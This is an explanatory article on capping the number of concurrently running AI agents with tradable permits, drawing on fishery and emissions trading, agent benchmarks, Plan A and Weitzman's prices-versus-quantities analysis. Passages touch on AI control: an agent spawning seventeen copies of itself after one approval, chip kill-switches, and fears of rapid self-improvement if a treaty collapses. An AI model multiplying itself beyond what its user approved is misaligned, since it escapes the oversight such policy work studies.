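# Capping the number of running AI agents with quotas and permits

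## What an agent instance is and how permit systems work

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to work through a task in many steps. It reads a request, chooses an action, uses a tool such as a web browser or a code editor, takes in the result and continues until the task is finished. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and look for faults in equipment. One model can run as thousands of agents at the same time. A government could cap the total number of agents running at once and require a permit for each. Such a system would borrow from the permits regulators already use to limit fishing and air pollution.

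### Weights, inference and instances

A trained AI model is mostly a file of numbers, called weights. Training is a long computation that adjusts the weights until the model's output is good. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference. A language model produces text in a loop. The chips use the weights to compute the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, add it to the text and repeat.

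An agent instance is one running execution of a model that works on a task with its own working memory and tools. The working memory holds the task's instructions, the model's earlier output and whatever the tools have returned. If one instance is repairing a payroll program while another books flights, the two may share all their weights but nothing else. *Project Think*, a post by the software hosting company Cloudflare, likewise describes each agent as a separate instance that serves one user and runs one task. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) counts one continuously running session of a model as an agent. An agent's deployer is the person or organisation that puts it to work, and may have had no part in building the model.

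Agent instances can start other instances. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical householder in 2030 who lets an agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, some to test the network and others to consult outside services. Each copy has its own task and memory, so eighteen agent instances are running, though the householder tapped "Yes" only once. Lawyers and engineers can dispute whether eighteen is the right count for every purpose.

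### How one server runs many instances

Instances on the same server can share one set of weights. To produce a token, a chip has to move the weights from its memory to its arithmetic circuits, and for a single instance this takes much longer than the arithmetic. The serving software therefore uses batching, which moves the weights once and computes the next step of many instances together. The instances also share processing time, so when one pauses, perhaps while a tool tests some code, the others use the time. Each instance still needs its own space on the server for its working memory.

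A larger batch yields more text in total, but each instance receives its text more slowly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a hardware benchmark built around that trade-off. The benchmark replays recorded coding sessions and measures each system with different numbers of agents running at once. In these sessions, the model reads an average of about 27,000 tokens per request and waits about a second for a typical tool. In the June 2026 results, one GB300 chip sustained 57.5 agents at once, compared with 1.4 for the older H200, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. The figures are fractional because they are averages over chips that work together. At the GB300's rate, a full rack of 72 chips would run about 4,100 agents. NVIDIA, which makes both chips, specifies that the model was DeepSeek-V4-Pro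 and that every agent had to receive its output at a set minimum speed. The numbers would be lower with a larger model or a stricter speed requirement.

Memory is one limit on the size of the batch. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that a system of B300 chips loaded with 384 agent sessions at once got through more work than B200 chips did, and attributes the difference to the B300's 50 percent larger memory.

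### Copying is cheap and running is not

"Copying" a model can mean two different things. One is copying its weights, which is like copying any other large file. A model with half a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which a fast office connection of 10 gigabits per second can send in about 13 minutes. Anyone may copy an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights for others to download and run on their own hardware.

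The other act is starting one more instance, which takes hardware. To run a terabyte of weights, somebody has to load them into the memory of specialised chips. The H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need thirteen of them. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) gives a price of 30,000 dollars per H100, so the deployer needs 390,000 dollars' worth of chips before the model can produce any output. Once the weights are loaded, each further instance is cheap until the batch is full, and then the deployer needs more chips.

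Electricity is the other running cost. The June benchmark put the GB300 at 61,400 agents per megawatt and the H200 at 2,600, or about 16 watts per agent on the new chip and 385 on the old one. Artificial Analysis measures only the power used by the chip and its memory, so cooling and the rest of the building are extra. Sixteen watts over a full day is 0.4 kilowatt-hours, which costs four cents at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. This cost is small, but it continues for as long as the instance runs. Arbel and colleagues base their legal proposal on the fact that an AI cannot run without compute, the processing capacity of chips. This dependence also gives regulators a way to enforce a cap on agents. They have little hope of finding every copy of a file, but running instances occupy physical machines that draw power.

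### How many agents run now

Nobody has a reliable count of the agents running worldwide. The Japanese edition of People's Daily Online, a Chinese state news site, reported that more than 4.95 million agents were operating in China in December 2026 (*AIエージェント495万超が稼働中 AIが自ら仕事をこなす時代に*, 2026). The report gives no source or counting method, so the figure could mean products in service or sessions running at one moment, and those totals can differ by a large factor.

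Capacity figures are much larger. Cloudflare allows a single customer account "tens of millions" of concurrently running agents, according to its *Limits* documentation page. Each of these agents is a stored record of up to one gigabyte with a small program attached, and it can wait indefinitely for a model elsewhere to respond. Most of them could be waiting with no model running for them, so the limit is a poor guide to how much inference is happening.

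In Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Li and Bye estimate that high-bandwidth memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models. They took the projected supply of this memory, the scarce component in AI chips, worked out how many GB300-class chips it would allow, and multiplied by the number of agents per chip. With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, their central estimate is 1.9 billion agents. They leave open whether there will be enough demand to use this capacity. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li calculates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw processing power grew 2.6 times.

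### A fisher's year under a catch share

A catch share is a right to a fixed fraction of a fishery's total allowed catch, and in many fisheries the holder can sell it or lease it out. Suppose a fisher holds half a percent of a cod fishery. In January biologists estimate the size of the stock, and the regulator sets the year's limit at 10,000 tonnes, so the fisher may catch 50 tonnes. Nobody else may take those 50 tonnes, so the fisher can wait for good weather or a good price instead of racing the other boats. At each landing somebody weighs the fish, and the regulator subtracts the weight from the fisher's balance.

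In September, with 42 tonnes landed, the boat's engine fails. The fisher leases the remaining 8 tonnes to a neighbour, who catches them. The next January the stock looks weaker and the regulator lowers the total to 8,000 tonnes. The fisher still holds half a percent, which is now 40 tonnes.

Older fishery rules often relied on limited-entry licences, each of which allowed one boat to fish with no limit on its catch. A regulator who issues 200 licences knows how many boats may fish but can only guess at the total catch.

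### A power plant's year under cap-and-trade

Emissions trading follows a similar yearly cycle. In a cap-and-trade system, the regulator issues a fixed number of tradable permits, called allowances in emissions law, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide. Under a method called grandfathering, the regulator gives plants free allowances in proportion to their past emissions. For example, a coal plant that used to emit a million tonnes a year would receive 900,000 allowances if the proportion were 0.9. Bornstein and Bedi write this rule as A = γ × H, where A is the number of allowances the plant receives, H is its past emissions and γ is the proportion, a factor between 0 and 1.

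By autumn the managers expect to emit 950,000 tonnes. They can cut 50,000 tonnes at a cost of 40 dollars a tonne, or buy 50,000 allowances at the market price of 30 dollars each. They buy the allowances for 1.5 million dollars. The seller is a gas plant that can cut its own emissions for 20 dollars a tonne, so it makes a profit of 10 dollars on each allowance it sells. At the end of the year the coal plant hands in 950,000 allowances, one for every tonne it emitted. If it had handed in too few, it would have owed a heavy penalty.

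Total emissions are the same as without the sale, but the trade changed who made the cut, which reduced its cost from two million dollars to one million. That saving is the main economic argument for tradable permits in any field.

### Inputs and outputs, moments and years

The coal plant's regulator and the fisher's regulator limit an output, tonnes emitted or tonnes landed, so they don't need to count boilers or boats. The limited-entry licence limits an input, the equipment that people use to produce the output. Inputs are often easier to see, since a boat in harbour is harder to hide than a box of cod. The weakness is that the same number of inputs can come to produce more output. Owners fit bigger engines and better sonar, and the same number of licensed boats takes more fish, a trend that fisheries researchers call effort creep.

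Limits also differ in the period they cover. The coal plant may run at full capacity in January and stand idle in May, because its limit applies to the year's total. A limit on how many things operate at once restricts activity only at the busiest times, and quiet periods don't offset busy ones. A cap on agent instances is this second kind of limit, and it applies to an input.

| Limit | What the regulator counts | Input or output | Period |
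|---|---|---|---|
| Catch share | Tonnes of fish landed | Output | Year |
| Emissions allowance | Tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted | Output | Year |
| Limited-entry licence | Boats allowed to fish | Input | Each moment |
| Days-at-sea limit | Days that boats spend fishing | Input | Year |
| Cap on agent instances | Agents running | Input | Each moment |

A cap on agent instances is most similar to a fishing licence, the oldest and crudest tool in the table, although proposals for AI permits tend to be modelled on emissions trading. The cap does not limit the agents' output, such as programs written, messages sent or trades placed, which can grow as models become faster and more capable.

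### A country with 1 million permits

In a hypothetical country, 1.2 million agent instances would run at once without a limit, about a quarter of the number that People's Daily Online gives for China. The government issues 1 million permits, each of which lets its holder run one instance at a time. Holders may trade permits, and the right to use one for a day sells for 2 dollars.

Agents differ in how much they earn their deployers each day after the cost of chips and power. Deployers will pay well over 2 dollars a day for permits to run the most valuable of the 1.2 million agents, but less than that for the least valuable. Trading therefore moves the permits to the million agents that earn the most, and the price settles at about 2 dollars, which is roughly what the last of those agents earns. The other 200,000 do not run. For example, an insurance company that wants to run 300 agents might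 hold only 250 permits. If 30 of the remaining 50 agents would earn 6 dollars a day each and 20 would earn 1 dollar, the company leases 30 more permits for a total of 60 dollars a day and leaves the other 20 agents switched off. Across the country, the use of the permits is worth 2 million dollars a day, or 730 million a year, and whoever first receives the permits receives that value.

Suppose deployers want to run only 400,000 agents at three in the morning. The other 600,000 permits go unused, and their holders cannot save the spare hours for the afternoon. A yearly cap on total agent-hours would let deployers use those hours later. One million agents running around the clock use 8.76 billion agent-hours a year, so under a cap of that size, deployers could run 12 million agents for one month and none for the other eleven.

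The number of permits also doesn't determine how much hardware the agents need. At the rates in the June benchmark, a million agents need about 17,400 GB300 chips or about 714,000 H200s.

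## What existing proposals would limit

No government or researcher appears to have proposed a cap on the number of agent instances running in a country. The closest proposals would limit things agents depend on, such as chips, computation or the training of new models. The number of agents could still grow under each of these proposals, because engineers keep finding ways to run more agents on the same hardware.

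### Permits to build robots and chips

The most detailed proposal is *Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *Plan A* is a story that runs to 2040, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development so that researchers have about a decade to learn how to make superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way) safe. The group presents the story as a recommendation and doesn't expect it to come true as written. It puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to an interview with Kokotajlo published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

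In the story's early 2030s, AI-run factories make robots and chips at a rapidly growing rate. The participating countries restrict this industry to special economic zones that all of them can monitor, and let robots and compute grow at most fourfold each year. Companies need a permit to build a robot or add compute. Governments auction the permits, which companies may resell, and distribute the revenue to the public as a Citizen's Dividend. The dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by a contributor to the plan. Rodriguez and Cox describe the growth limit as one doubling a year, but in a passage about GDP, so their figure and the fourfold limit probably measure different things.

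In the story, the US cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100 chips. Companies want many more, and a robot permit costs about $200,000. If all 80 million robots needed a permit at that price, the permits would be worth $16 trillion, roughly half of current annual US output. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) treats the scheme as equivalent to a tax on capital that pays for a basic income. According to the paper, the scheme has one advantage over an ordinary tax, which is that it is harder to evade because companies pay before they build.

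A Plan A permit covers building a chip, and the owner can then run as many agents on it as it will hold. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 and ran 1.4 agents in the June benchmark. At that rate, a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents would allow about 7 billion agents on H200s. A GB300 has about two and a half times the processing power of an H100, so the same cap would allow 2 billion GB300s. At 57.5 agents each, they would run 115 billion agents, about 16 times as many as the H200s.

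*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, reports that the plan also limits inference worldwide, with lower limits for services that give users more privacy. Providers may devote 100,000 H100-equivalents to consumer services that keep no record of what users send, 100 million to services with a weaker, probabilistic form of that guarantee, and 100 billion to services with no guarantee. At the H200's rate, only about 140,000 agents worldwide could run in full privacy. The largest limit is 20 times the US compute cap for 2032, so it would restrict very little at first.

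Two smaller measures would also affect which agents run. Kokotajlo's list of near-term policies includes a rule that AI companies devote, for example, 80 percent of their compute to customers and 20 percent to research. This would limit the agents that help build better AI, but almost no others. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that the plan might also extend cap-and-trade to consumer hardware if production roughly doubled.

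The case for these limits depends on the belief that superintelligence is near. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, shares that belief but agrees that people who don't should oppose Plan A, since it would impose large burdens to prevent a danger they consider distant.

### Dividing the robots between countries

The robot cap may be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because there is no obvious way to divide it. China has about five times as many industrial robots as the United States and about four times as many people. If each country's cap were based on the robots it already had, China would keep its lead, and the United States would object. Allowing each country the same number of robots per person would shrink that lead, so China would have reason to object.

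The countries would also have to agree on what a robot is. A self-driving lorry, a warehouse cart and a factory welding arm might or might not count, and every government would favour a definition that left out the machines it depends on most. These arguments could hold up the rest of the agreement. To avoid that, the countries could sign the deal on chips first and add robots a year or two later. Even then, American politicians might disagree about how many robots to allow, with Democrats wanting a low cap to protect jobs and Republicans a high one to create wealth.

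*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the more general objection that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between countries. In one episode of the plan's story, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI models to keep learning after training. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until China gives way. The critique argues that governments would hesitate to sign an agreement that settled disputes this way. In a reply to the post, the plan's team say they debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better procedure, and think even a loose agreement would be better than none. The objection matters for any international cap because somebody would have to reset each country's limit whenever conditions changed.

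### If the deal collapses

Plan A pauses progress in AI software from about 2030 but lets the stock of chips keep growing. Tom Davidson objects to this combination in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a post from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He argues that if the deal collapsed, developers would return to the race with far more chips than they had when the deal began, and their AI systems could then improve themselves much faster.

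Davidson bases his estimate on the AI Futures Project's own figures, in which compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes self-improvement about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so self-improvement would run 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast in 2033 and 625 times as fast in 2040. A year of progress would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

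The true speed-up would probably be smaller. Some experiments take a week however many chips a laboratory has, and researchers often need the result of one before they can design the next. But even a small part of Davidson's speed-up would leave governments very little time to react.

The plan would make the new chips easy to destroy. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China can reach them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other country kept sending them an encrypted message. If one country broke the deal, the other would destroy the violator's data centres and expect to lose its own in return. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the aim is to return everyone to roughly where they stood before the deal.

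Davidson doubts that the threat would work. Inspectors might need days to detect a breach, and by then the cheating country could have copied its improved models to a safe place. It could also send troops to defend its data centres. His main worry is that the other country might decide not to strike. Retaliation would destroy that country's own data centres, chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of its economy, and it would still be behind in the race. The fear of retaliation that stops countries from attacking under nuclear deterrence would therefore stop it from enforcing the deal.

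As an alternative, Davidson leans towards halting hardware growth and letting software improve slowly. A commenter on Forethought's site thought this would be meaningfully worse, because software progress is harder to predict and govern than compute.

A cap on running agents could create a similar reserve of unused chips. Suppose the country with 1 million permits never raised the number, while its hardware improved by a factor of 4.6 a year, the worldwide rate that Li calculated. The hardware could run 1.2 million agents at the start, 5.5 million after one year and 25 million after two. If the government then suspended the cap, the number of agents could multiply within hours. Deployers would buy fewer chips if they could not use them, so the real reserve would be smaller. But developers would still buy chips for training, and many of those can also run agents.

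### Chip quotas by country

The United States briefly limited exports of advanced AI chips by country. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, exempted 18 close allies and kept the existing restrictions on China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Most other countries got a quota of processing power equal to about 50,000 H100 chips through 2027, which they could double by signing a security agreement with the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count toward the quota.

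In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. As a result, there is no evidence of how well the quotas would have worked.

At 1.4 agents per chip, 50,000 chips would run about 70,000 agents. The quota would not have limited a country to that number, because its companies could still have rented agents running on American servers. Trading permits lowers the cost of cap-and-trade, but the rule made no provision for trading quotas, so a country that needed only half its quota could not have sold the rest to a neighbour.

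### Tradable allowances for inference

Bornstein and Bedi would limit the electrical power that companies use for inference. Each large AI company would receive free allowances every year and could sell or save any it did not need. Training would be exempt because limiting it might harm research. The goals are to save energy and help smaller companies compete. Bornstein and Bedi do not base their argument on the number of agents, but the scheme would apply to agents because running them is inference.

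The proposal includes a mathematical model of one company. Let x be the amount of computation the company uses for inference in a year. More computation makes the model's errors rarer, with diminishing returns, and the formula for the remaining error is 1/x^k, where k is a positive constant. Each unit of computation costs a. The company chooses x to make the following quantity as large as possible:

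u(x) = −1/x^k − a·x

When the company uses x units of computation, one more unit reduces the error by about k/x^(k+1) and costs a. The company keeps adding units until the reduction equals the cost, at x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If k is 1 and a is 0.01, the company uses √100 = 10 units.

Under the scheme, the company receives allowances for F units and can buy or sell allowances at a price b per unit. If it uses x units, it sells the other F − x, or buys the difference if x is larger than F. The quantity to maximise becomes:

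u(x) = −1/x^k − a·x + b·(F − x)

Each unit now costs a + b, because a company that uses an allowance gives up the chance to sell it. The best choice is therefore x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). If b is also 0.01, the company uses √50 units, or about 7.07, 29 percent less than before.

The number of allowances, F, does not appear in this result, so the company uses 7.07 units whether the government gives it 5 allowances or 50. A tax of 0.01 per unit would have the same effect. The model therefore shows that computation falls when its price rises, but not what a cap would do. Under a cap, the government fixes the total, and the price moves until the amounts that companies want to buy and sell are equal. Bornstein and Bedi leave out that step by choosing the price in advance.

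The missing step is easy to add if all companies are identical. No company can buy from another, so each has to use exactly its own allowances, and the price must be b = k/F^(k+1) − a. The table uses the same values of k and a.

| Allowances per company | Use if the price is fixed at 0.01 | What each company wants to do | Price that balances the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.07 | Buy 2.07 | 0.03 |
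| 7.07 | 7.07 | Neither buy nor sell | 0.01 |
| 10 | 7.07 | Sell 2.93 | 0 |

In the last row, every company wants to sell and none wants to buy, so the price falls to zero. Each company goes back to using 10 units, and the cap has no effect.

Bornstein and Bedi also find that the scheme can leave a company better off if it receives enough allowances, which in this example means more than 8.28. If purchases and sales balance at a price of 0.01, the average company has 7.07 allowances, so it loses. The companies that gain do so at the expense of those that have to buy allowances.

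The allocation rule weakens the scheme further. A company's allowances equal the number of operations its chips currently perform times a benchmark, the power an efficient company needs for each operation, with a possible adjustment for special cases. If a company doubles its computation, it gets twice as many allowances, and the national total rises too. Bornstein and Bedi leave computation uncapped to avoid driving companies abroad.

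The rule also changes the model's result, because F now grows with x. A company exactly as efficient as the benchmark receives enough allowances to cover each extra unit it uses, so the extra cost b disappears and the company uses 10 units again. A less efficient company whose allowances cover only 90 percent of its use pays an extra 0.001 per unit and uses 9.53 units. Bornstein and Bedi mention the European Union's practice of averaging output over two years, which would delay the reward for growth but not remove it.

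The remaining incentive is to use less power per operation, which would save energy but could increase the number of agents. In the June benchmark, GB300 chips ran about 24 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s. A company that switched to the newer chips could meet a strict efficiency benchmark and run many more agents on the same electricity.

### Risk-weighted permits for training

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, February 2026) proposes a cap on AI training. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, mainly by how much compute they use, and limit their total compute over a given period. Developers would need permits for this compute and could trade them. The regulator would audit developers at random and raise the penalty for repeated breaches.

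The number of permits for a run would also depend on its risk. Independent evaluators would judge the developer's safeguards and the danger of misuse, and set a multiplier. A run that uses 100 units of compute would need 80 permits with a multiplier of 0.8 and 150 with a multiplier of 1.5. Spending on safety would therefore reduce a developer's permit bill. Developers would also have a strong motive to pressure the evaluators, since lowering the multiplier from 1.5 to 0.8 would cut the bill by almost half.

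The multiplier lets total compute vary. A thousand permits cover 1,250 units of training if every run has a multiplier of 0.8, but only 667 if every run has a multiplier of 1.5. This fits the aim of limiting risk for Christoph, who writes that "compute is not harm". Christoph also acknowledges the weakness that developers might split a large training run into pieces that each fall below the threshold.

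A cap on training has little direct effect on how many agents run. If a government banned all new training, deployers could keep adding agents based on existing models as long as they could get chips. The cap could slow the growth in what each agent can do, which might matter more than the number of agents for some kinds of harm.

### The nearest things to an instance cap

AI companies already limit how much each customer can run. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes these quotas as a tool for regulators, because a provider can change them without installing new equipment. Anthropic's lowest tier allows 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens per minute, while its Tier 4 allows 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens. The average request in the June benchmark contained about 27,000 tokens. If every token counted toward the limit, a customer on the lowest tier could make one such request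 a minute and a customer on Tier 4 about 370.

A regulator who knew how often a typical agent makes a request could convert these figures into a rough limit on agents. But the quotas apply to each customer separately, so the total rises whenever a provider signs up another customer. To set a national cap, the regulator would have to limit the total across all customers and providers.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that when an agent copies itself, each copy be registered separately, with permissions that cannot exceed those of the agent that created it. A master document would set ceilings for the whole group of copies and a policy on further copying, which could include a maximum number of copies. That maximum would apply only to one deployer's agents, so the national total could keep growing even if every deployer obeyed its own limit.

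Other proposals restrict what an agent may be like. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) recommends legal ceilings on a system's agency, which is roughly how independently it can act, and compares them to emission standards. In the United States, the draft AI AGENT Act would provide for outside certification of agents and common ways to verify their identity and registration, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Certification would not limit how many copies of an agent a deployer could run. But if the law required a separate registration for every running instance, a regulator would have most of what it needs to count them.

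## Choosing the harm to reduce and the tool to reduce it

A government with a complete register of running agents would still have to decide why it wanted fewer of them. It might want to slow job losses, keep agents few enough for people to supervise, stop them from crowding websites and courts, or save electricity. The number of agents is a reasonable measure of only some of these harms.

### Job losses

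A company replaces workers when agents do the same work more cheaply, so job losses depend on how much work agents do and in which occupations. One fast agent may do the work of ten slow ones, and an agent that books its owner's holidays may replace no workers.

Trading makes a cap even less suitable for this purpose. In the hypothetical country with 1 million permits, only agents that would earn less than 2 dollars a day stop running. An agent that replaces a clerk earning 150 dollars a day is worth far more, so its deployer buys a permit and the clerk still loses the job. Growiec and colleagues expect the wage for work that AI can fully automate to fall to the cost of having AI do it. If one agent replaces one worker, a 2-dollar permit raises that wage by only 2 dollars a day. To save the clerk's job, the government would have to issue so few permits that their price approached 150 dollars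 a day.

Instead of capping the number of agents, it would be better to limit the work they may do, such as the share of insurance claims they may settle. However, each occupation would need its own rule.

### Supervision

Suppose the country has 20,000 people trained to supervise agents, and each can watch 50. Together they can watch 1 million agents, and any beyond that run unwatched. In this case harm does rise with the number of instances, and sharply once the supervisors are fully occupied. A cap on instances fits this purpose better than it fits the others.

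A national cap is still an imperfect fit, because supervisors' workload depends on how many actions agents take, such as payments and changes to software. If agents become twice as fast, each supervisor can watch only 25 instead of 50, so the same million agents need 40,000 supervisors. A limit on the number of agents per supervisor would work better, since the regulator could lower it as agents sped up, and the total could grow as deployers trained more staff. A national cap makes more sense if the scarce people work for the government, such as investigators who respond when an agent causes damage, because deployers can't hire more of them.

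### Crowded websites and courts

Crowding depends on how many requests reach one place. Suppose a court can process 100 filings a day, and they arrive at random times. In the simplest queueing model, if n filings arrive each day, each takes an average of 1/(100 − n) days. That is a tenth of a day when 90 arrive and a full day when 99 arrive. If 100 or more arrive each day, the backlog keeps growing.

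A national cap would do almost nothing about this. If 1,000 of the 1 million permitted agents each sent this court one filing a day, it would receive ten times what it can process. The court could instead limit filings per person, and a website can limit requests per visitor, much as AI companies limit each customer's use. These limits only work if the court or website can tell when a thousand agents belong to the same deployer.

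### Electricity

The harm from electricity use depends on how much power agents use and how utilities generate it. A million agents would draw about 16 megawatts on GB300 chips but 385 on H200s. A limit or tax on electricity would target this harm more accurately than a cap on agents. It would also be easier to enforce because, as Growiec and colleagues point out, existing infrastructure measures electricity use.

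Another option is to limit the construction of data centres. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. But companies could still upgrade the chips in existing data centres and run more agents there.

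### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities

A government can reduce an activity by limiting its quantity or by taxing it. If the government knew everyone's costs, the choice would not matter. In the hypothetical country, a cap of 1 million agents produces a permit price of 2 dollars a day, and a tax of 2 dollars a day would leave 1 million agents running.

The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), asked whether setting a price or a quantity works better when the government is unsure of the costs. He gives the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply them is inefficient, because some airlines can fly more cheaply than others. But if the government offers a price per flight, too few planes may come, which would be disastrous.

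His formula for the expected advantage of a price over a quantity limit is:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

A tax is better if Δ is positive, and a cap is better if Δ is negative. To apply the formula to agents, let q be the number of agents that deployers switch off because of the policy. C(q) is the cost to deployers of switching them off, and B(q) is the harm prevented.

- C″ is the rate at which the cost of switching off one more agent rises as q grows. It is positive because deployers switch off their least valuable agents first.
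- B″ is the rate at which the benefit of switching off one more agent changes. It is negative when the first agents to go prevent the most harm.
- σ² is the variance of the government's error about the cost of switching off one more agent. For an estimate that is right on average, this is the average of the squared error.

The formula comes from comparing the two tools when the government is wrong about costs. If switching off one more agent costs θ more than the government expected, the number of agents stays the same under a cap, but under a tax of p deployers keep an extra y = θ/C″ agents running. This saves them (p + θ)y − C″y²/2 and causes extra harm of py − B″y²/2. The saving minus the harm is θ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²), which averages σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²) because the average of θ² is σ².

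The sign of Δ depends only on B″ + C″. The government should fix the number of agents if harm rises steeply with each extra agent, because a mistake about the number then does a lot of damage. It should fix the price if harm rises steadily while deployers' costs change quickly.

### One case for a cap and one for a tax

In the hypothetical country, the cost of switching off one more agent rises from zero to 2 dollars a day over the first 200,000 agents. If we count agents in units of 100,000, C″ is 1. Suppose the government's estimate of this cost is equally likely to be 1 dollar too high or 1 dollar too low. Then σ² is also 1, and Δ is in units of 100,000 dollars a day.

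A cap suits harm that comes from overstretched supervision. Suppose one more agent causes 2 dollars of harm a day when 1 million are running, and this amount rises by 4 dollars with every further 100,000 agents because supervisors fall behind. Then B″ is −4 and Δ = (−4 + 1)/2 = −1.5, so the cap is better by 150,000 dollars a day on average.

Suppose the government wants to reduce carbon emissions, and every agent runs on a coal-powered H200 and does 2 dollars of climate damage a day. The country's agents produce such a small part of the world's emissions that one more agent adds the same damage whether 900,000 or 1.1 million others are running. B″ is therefore practically zero and Δ = (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, so the tax is better by 50,000 dollars a day.

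The table shows what happens in each case if agents turn out to be worth a dollar a day more than the government expected.

| | Supervision | Carbon emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of agents | 1.02 million | 1.1 million |
| Number under the cap | 1 million | 1 million |
| Number under the tax | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |
| Daily loss under the cap | 10,000 dollars | 50,000 dollars |
| Daily loss under the tax | 160,000 dollars | 0 |

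As with supervision, the harm from crowding rises steeply, with court delays growing sharply near 100 filings a day. A limit is therefore better than a fee, as long as it applies to filings. A limit can also be better for electricity where the local grid is near its maximum and a small overload could cause a blackout.

Job losses are harder to classify. If people who lose their jobs can usually find others, each further loss does about the same harm, which favours a tax. But Weitzman assumes that the government's errors about costs are unrelated to its errors about harm. With job losses, the two errors probably rise and fall together, because agents become more valuable to deployers as they do more of workers' tasks. A tax would then let more agents run just when each one did more damage. Accounting for this means subtracting the covariance of the two errors, divided by C″, from Δ. If B″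 is zero and every dollar of unexpected value brings 50 cents of unexpected harm, Δ falls from 0.5 to zero, and the tax loses its advantage.

Practical differences can outweigh the formula. Weitzman notes that a price is at a disadvantage when inspectors can't easily measure how much of something a company produces but can check whether it meets a standard, as with pollution that seeps out of open-pit mines. Checking whether an agent has a permit may likewise be easier than measuring everything it does.

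Uncertainty about something other than costs can also change which tool is better. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) report a later finding by Weitzman that taxes are better than tradable quotas when the size of a fish stock is uncertain. Under a tax, boats stop when the remaining fish are too scarce to catch at a profit, whereas under a quota they may keep fishing a stock that is smaller than the regulator thought.

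According to *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the things they cover are not perfect substitutes. For example, if travel companies sold 10,000 permits to hospitals, the people who supervise medical agents might have too much work, while those who supervise the travel companies' agents had too little. Separate limits for the two industries would prevent that.

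### A tax on AI output

A token tax is a charge on the tokens that AI models process or produce. It tracks the amount of work more closely than a charge per agent, since an idle agent incurs no tax. At one dollar per million tokens, the tax on the average request in the June benchmark would be 2.7 cents, so an agent's total tax would reach 2 dollars after about 74 requests.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, consider the tax as a source of revenue for a time when AI does most work and governments can no longer rely on taxing wages. To avoid discouraging production, they would at first apply it only to final, non-business uses. A family would pay tax on the agent that books its holiday, but an insurance company would pay none on agents that process claims. For the same reason, they would delay taxes on compute until a later stage, when AI systems themselves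 absorb a growing share of the economy's resources.

This version of the tax would not slow job losses, because it exempts the agents most likely to replace workers. A tax meant to protect jobs would have to fall on business use. Korinek and Lockwood do not analyse taxes meant to change behaviour.

A token tax might still help the people who lose their jobs if the government gave them the revenue. Growiec and colleagues find that the tax could reduce inequality in the short run, possibly more than a tax on capital, because fewer people own AI than own other capital. They expect the effect to fade as AI software becomes abundant and most income goes to the owners of chips and robots.

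### Liability

Under a liability rule, a deployer pays for the damage its agents cause, and the government doesn't have to set a cap or a price in advance. The rule works best when the victim can trace the damage to one deployer, for example when a poorly supervised agent deletes a customer's records. It works badly when the damage is more than the deployer can pay for. A company with $1 million that causes $100 million of damage pays for only 1 percent of it.

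Liability would do little for the other purposes. A worker who loses a job to an agent usually has no legal claim against the deployer, and no single filing causes a court's backlog.

Prosecutors can also influence how companies supervise their agents. In December 2026, the US Justice Department published guidance on judging compliance programmes at companies that develop or use what it calls Super Intelligence. Officials emphasised controls on agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026).

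### Licences without a limit on numbers

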